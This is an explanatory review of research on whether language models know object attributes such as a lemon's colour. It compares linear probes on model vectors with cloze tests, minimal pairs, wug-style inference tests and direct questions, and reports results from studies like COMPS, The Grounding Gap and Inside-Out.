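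The third condition is needed because representations can be wrong. If a map puts a town in the wrong place, people who use it will go the wrong way. Similarly, if the vector for "kangaroo" represents the animal as having four legs, the model should produce sentences that fit four-legged animals. The probe on Gemma's vectors did classify kangaroos as four-legged, but this alone does not show an error in the model. The probe may have learned a rule that works for most animals and applied it to a vector that the model uses correctly. To find out whether the error is in the model or only in the probe, a researcher would have to check whether Gemma also writes about kangaroos as if they had four legs, and whether changing the vector along the probe's direction corrects the mistake.

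## Do probe results match what models say about objects?

Researchers can also test a language model on lemons by asking it questions about them. These tests use only the model's output, so they need no classifier or access to its vectors. Comparing the results with probe scores gives some idea of whether the model can express the information that a probe finds.

### Three ways to ask

A cloze test gives the model a sentence with a gap, such as "A lemon is ___", and checks which words the model ranks highest. A minimal-pair test compares two sentences that differ in one word, such as "A robin can fly" and "A penguin can fly". The model passes if it gives the true sentence the higher probability. Researchers can also ask the model a direct question, such as "Is a lemon yellow?"

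All these tests are sensitive to wording, and cloze tests have further problems. "Sour" completes "A lemon is ___" as well as "yellow" does, and a one-word gap cannot fit *has a long neck*. Models may also favour frequent words whatever the object is, or ignore negation. If a model completes both "A lemon is ___" and "A lemon is not ___" with "yellow", it has only associated "lemon" with "yellow". A probe avoids these problems because it takes a vector for "lemon" and gives a yes or no for one attribute.

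Probes have a different weakness, as Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022) point out in *COMPS*. Some attributes apply to exactly the same objects in the norms. If this is true of *is an animal* and *can breathe*, their probes train on the same labels and get the same score, even if the model has far better information about one than the other. Testing the model with sentences can separate the two, because each sentence names the attribute. This test also trains no classifier, so the tester's labels can't have taught one the answer.

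Prompting a model and measuring the probabilities it assigns to sentences do not always give the same result. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared sentence probabilities with prompts that asked models to judge language. The probabilities were the better measure, and the two methods agreed less as the prompts became less direct. A wrong answer to a prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

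### Guessing the object

Weir, Poliak and Van Durme (2020), in *Probing Neural Language Models for Human Tacit Assumptions*, hid the object and gave its attributes as clues. For each of 266 objects, they started with the attribute that most CSLB participants had listed and added others one at a time, up to ten in total, which made 2,660 prompts. They tested two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa, which has BERT's design but was trained on more text. For "A ___ has fur", the large RoBERTa ranked "dog", "cat" and "fox" highest. After eight clues, including *is big*, *has claws* and *lives in woods*, it ranked the right answer, "bear", first.

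The score was the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 for each right word ranked first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on. The large RoBERTa scored 0.23 with one clue. With ten clues, the four models scored between about 0.5 and 0.85. Some answers that lost points were hardly errors. For "telephone", the large RoBERTa's first choice was "phone", and the ten clues for "buffalo" fit a cow equally well.

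None of the models had trained on the norms, so the results cannot come from learned labels. But a correct guess after ten clues does not show which clues the model used. Visual attributes helped less than functional or encyclopedic ones, possibly because text leaves perceptual attributes out. Weir and colleagues mention another possible reason. The average perceptual attribute applies to about six CSLB objects and the average non-perceptual one to three, so a perceptual clue rules out fewer objects.

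They also had the models list attributes. For "Everyone knows that a bear has ___", the large RoBERTa ranked "teeth", "claws" and "eyes" highest, while people had most often listed fur, claws and teeth. "Eyes" counted as wrong, although bears have them. The prompt's wording mattered even more. The model's average precision on "has" prompts was 0.32, and it fell by nearly 0.3 when the researchers dropped "Everyone knows that". Both BERT models completed nearly every "made of" prompt with "wood", and the large BERT's top answer for what a motorcycle has was "crashed".

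### Cloze tests and classifiers on the same nouns

*ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly* (Apidianaki and Garí Soler, 2021) applies both methods to the same kind of data. It begins with cloze tests on 509 McRae nouns for which people had listed adjectives. The best of the eleven sentence patterns was "Most balloons are ___". With it, BERT-large's top ten words included at least one listed adjective for 287 nouns (56.4%). Two of the singular patterns did worse than a list of the words that most often precede the noun in web text.

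As with probes, gaps in the norms made the scores too low. For "Mittens are generally ___", BERT suggested colours and words such as "thick", but people had listed "knitted" and "colourful".

A second cloze test is easier to compare with a classifier because both used judgments of how widely an attribute applies. Three people judged whether an attribute holds for all, most, some, few or no members of a class. Apidianaki and Garí Soler took 788 typical pairs, such as bananas and *healthy*, and 808 less typical ones, such as apples and *red*. They then had BERT fill in the blank in sentences like "___ bananas are healthy". If BERT's completions reflected the difference, they should have favored "all" for the typical pairs and "some" for the others.

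BERT-base did not reliably rank "all" above "some" for typical pairs and below it for less typical ones. When both words were among its top ten predictions, "all" ranked higher for 56% of the typical pairs, and "some" ranked higher for only 34% of the less typical ones. Its top prediction was "the" for 86% of the typical pairs. The rankings mostly followed how common the words are in general.

The classifier was a logistic regression trained on features computed from frozen BERT-base vectors, with equal numbers of typical and less typical pairs. No adjective appeared in both the training and the test data, so the classifier could not simply learn that *small* is often typical.

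| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| word2vec vectors | 55.9% |
| fastText vectors | 59.3% |
| BERT, frozen | 65.8% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 69.7% |

Guessing would score about 50%, so BERT's vectors therefore contained some information about typicality that the cloze test did not detect. The advantage is modest, and the classifier may have had an easier task because some of its less typical pairs came from web text and were as odd as "useless pistol".

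### Minimal pairs and the wug

Misra, Rayz and Ettinger built their minimal pairs from CSLB labels for 521 objects, after filling in many gaps by hand. (Participants had listed *can breathe* for only 6 of 152 animals.) They matched each object that has an attribute with four that lack it. Three were similar to it, according to a taxonomy, the number of shared attributes or GloVe vectors, and the fourth was random. For a zebra and *has striped patterns*, the four were a horse, a deer, a giraffe and a bat. A model passes the first comparison if

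log p(has striped patterns | A zebra) > log p(has striped patterns | A horse)

The attribute is the same on both sides, so a common phrase gives neither object an advantage.

The largest of the 22 models tested was GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters. Accuracy was as much as 25 points lower when the two objects were similar than when they were random. GPT-J had the best score on similar objects, 76%, while the lowest score on random ones was 71%. GPT-J got all four comparisons right in 53% of cases, compared with 6% for guessing. So a model's output can depend on broad categories, much as a probe's does.

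Another test introduced an invented animal: "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly." To pass, a model had to apply a property of robins to the new animal. The hardest version added a second invented animal as a distractor, placing "A dax is a penguin" either before the sentence about the robin or just after it.

| Test | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sentences about animals | 67.1% |
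| A wug | 68.9% |
| A wug, with the distractor mentioned first | 59.2% |
| A wug, with the distractor in between | 47.2% |

The second row may not show successful reasoning, because the models also chose correctly for 41% of the wug sentences whose ordinary versions they had got wrong. They cannot have reached those answers by applying knowledge they had already shown about the animal. With the distractor in between, GPT-J scored up to 26 points below chance, because it tended to assign the attribute to the last animal mentioned.

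Part of this failure came from the bare format of the test. *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models* (Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald, 2024) repeated the distractor test on 12 models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. Without examples, the models that had not been trained to follow instructions performed at chance. With up to six worked examples and an instruction, they did about as well as on ordinary sentences.

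The researchers then turned the last sentence into a question, such as "Which one of them has a flat tail?" With this change, several models picked the animal in the same position as the correct answer in the examples. The four models trained to follow instructions generally scored above chance on both versions, although one, OLMo, tended to pick whichever animal came first.

### Answers from newer models

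Models have become much better at judging attributes. GPT-4o was accurate enough on clear cases that Suresh and colleagues used it to help complete their norms. *The Missing Minimal Pair*, from October 2026, still uses minimal pairs, comparing the probabilities of sentences such as "The cucumber is cool" and "The cucumber is warm".

Free listing gives different results. *The Grounding Gap* tested 21 models in 2026, including that spring's leading ones. In one experiment, the models listed five properties for each word. The researchers sorted these into four kinds, such as properties of the thing itself and of situations in which it occurs, and correlated the share of each kind with its share in people's lists. In another, the models rated how strongly they related 751 nouns to colour, taste, movement and other dimensions. The table gives the models' correlations with people.

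| Model | Listing, abstract words | Listing, concrete words | Rating, senses | Rating, movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

Two groups of people would correlate above 0.9 on the listing task. The paper concludes that the gap is specific to abstract words, but a correlation of about 0.5 for concrete words is still far below human agreement. A low correlation does not show that the models' answers were false, because the researchers compared the kinds of property that models and people mentioned and did not score whether the properties were true. For example, someone who describes a dog by its legs and tail may know as much about dogs as someone who mentions walks.

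The ratings for the senses are much closer to people's, although Xu, Peng and colleagues had found weaker agreement on sensory dimensions in earlier models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the correlation for the senses rose sharply with model size, from −0.09 at 4 billion parameters to 0.70 at 27 billion. Most direct comparisons of probes and answers use models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the mismatches may be smaller or absent in the largest models.

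### When the probe succeeds and the answer fails

The smallest Gemma 3 model's sensory ratings were useless, but *The Grounding Gap* found features in its internal activity that matched human ratings much better. The paper used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's vectors into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For most dimensions, including sensory ones, the best-matching features correlated with human ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. These correlations may be partly luck, because the researchers picked the best of many features.

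In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, He, Nie and colleagues (2024) compared probes, sentence probabilities and direct questions on the COMPS sentences and on tests of grammar, using versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Probes scored highest and direct questions lowest. He, Nie and colleagues take the probe as the best measure of what the models have learned. But the probe was trained on labelled sentences of the same kind, while the other two methods used the model without further training. The sentences also named the attribute, which raises the same problem as in Da and Kasai's experiment.

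*XCOMPS* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B in 17 languages and reports that sentence probabilities and probe scores were highly correlated, though one measure could still be consistently higher than the other. Accuracy was again lower when the objects were similar.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, made the comparison more exact by defining knowledge in a way that applies to both probes and output. They take a question, a set of plausible answers and some method of scoring each answer. The degree of knowledge is then

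K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer)

One of their questions was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma 2 9B's candidates included two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, such as "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58. That gives eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. When the researchers ranked the answers by the model's probability of producing them, three pairs were in the right order, so K was 0.375. When they asked the model whether each answer was true and used the probability of "True", K was 0.625. A linear probe on the model's hidden state ranked all eight pairs correctly, for a K of 1.

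On this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher K than any score based on its output. Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers per question and added the correct answer if it was missing. The probe had a higher K than the best output-based score for every model and type of question, by a relative average of 40% (57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama). For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

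This is better evidence of a mismatch than most, because the strongest output-based score was the probability of "True", which also lets the model process each proposed answer. But the probe had an advantage because it was trained on separate questions with labelled answers. The facts were also obscure, and the models' usual answers were right only 21% of the time. The gap is probably smaller for things like lemons and zebras, because models already answer most simple questions about them correctly.

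### When the answer succeeds and the probe fails

A linear probe can also miss what a model is able to express, as Hernandez and colleagues' results on relations suggest.

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, counted mismatches in both directions. They tested two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, on three sets of factual questions: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions from web searches), SciQ (science exam questions) and CREAK (true and false statements written by crowd workers). These are GPT-J's results. Guessing would score about 50% on SciQ and CREAK.

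| Method | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | 61.8% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| Linear probe | 62.5% | 88.6% | 71.0% |
| Weighted mix of both | 62.7% | 90.5% | 71.3% |

On BoolQ and SciQ, the model's answer was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Combining the two methods did best on SciQ because they were good at different questions. In most mismatches on these two datasets, at least one of the two had low confidence.

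Some of the probe's lead comes from its training. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL to answer the questions, its answers scored 6.9 points higher than the original model's probe on SciQ and 4.0 points higher on CREAK, but 1.7 points lower on BoolQ. A fair comparison should therefore use the same labelled examples for both the probe and the model's answers.

### What "knows" should mean

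Whether a model knows that lemons are yellow depends partly on what counts as knowing. The weakest requirement is that a probe can read the attribute from the model's vectors. Meeting it is useful to engineers, because information that a probe can extract may improve the model's output. When Gekhman and colleagues let their probe choose among the 1,000 answers, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. But a probe's success may partly reflect what the probe learned from its labels, and the model may never use the information.

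Requiring the model to give the right answer is closer to how people judge one another's knowledge, and the answer is what matters to someone using the model. But a single wording is a poor test, as RoBERTa showed by doing much worse without "Everyone knows that". The formal definition in *Inside-Out* therefore averages K over all ways of asking the question, although the experiments used only one wording per question because of the cost.

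A stricter requirement is that the model apply the fact consistently. A model that predicts that robins can fly should also predict that a wug can fly when the prompt says a wug is a robin, and a remark about penguins should not change that prediction. This requirement best distinguishes knowing a fact from repeating a phrase, but perfect consistency is too strict a standard. Misra, Rayz and Ettinger did not test people on their distractors, so their study leaves open whether people would resist them.

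It therefore makes more sense to measure consistency by degree. For example, GPT-J got all four comparisons right 53% of the time, and that figure is better evidence of what the model knows than its accuracy on zebras and bats.
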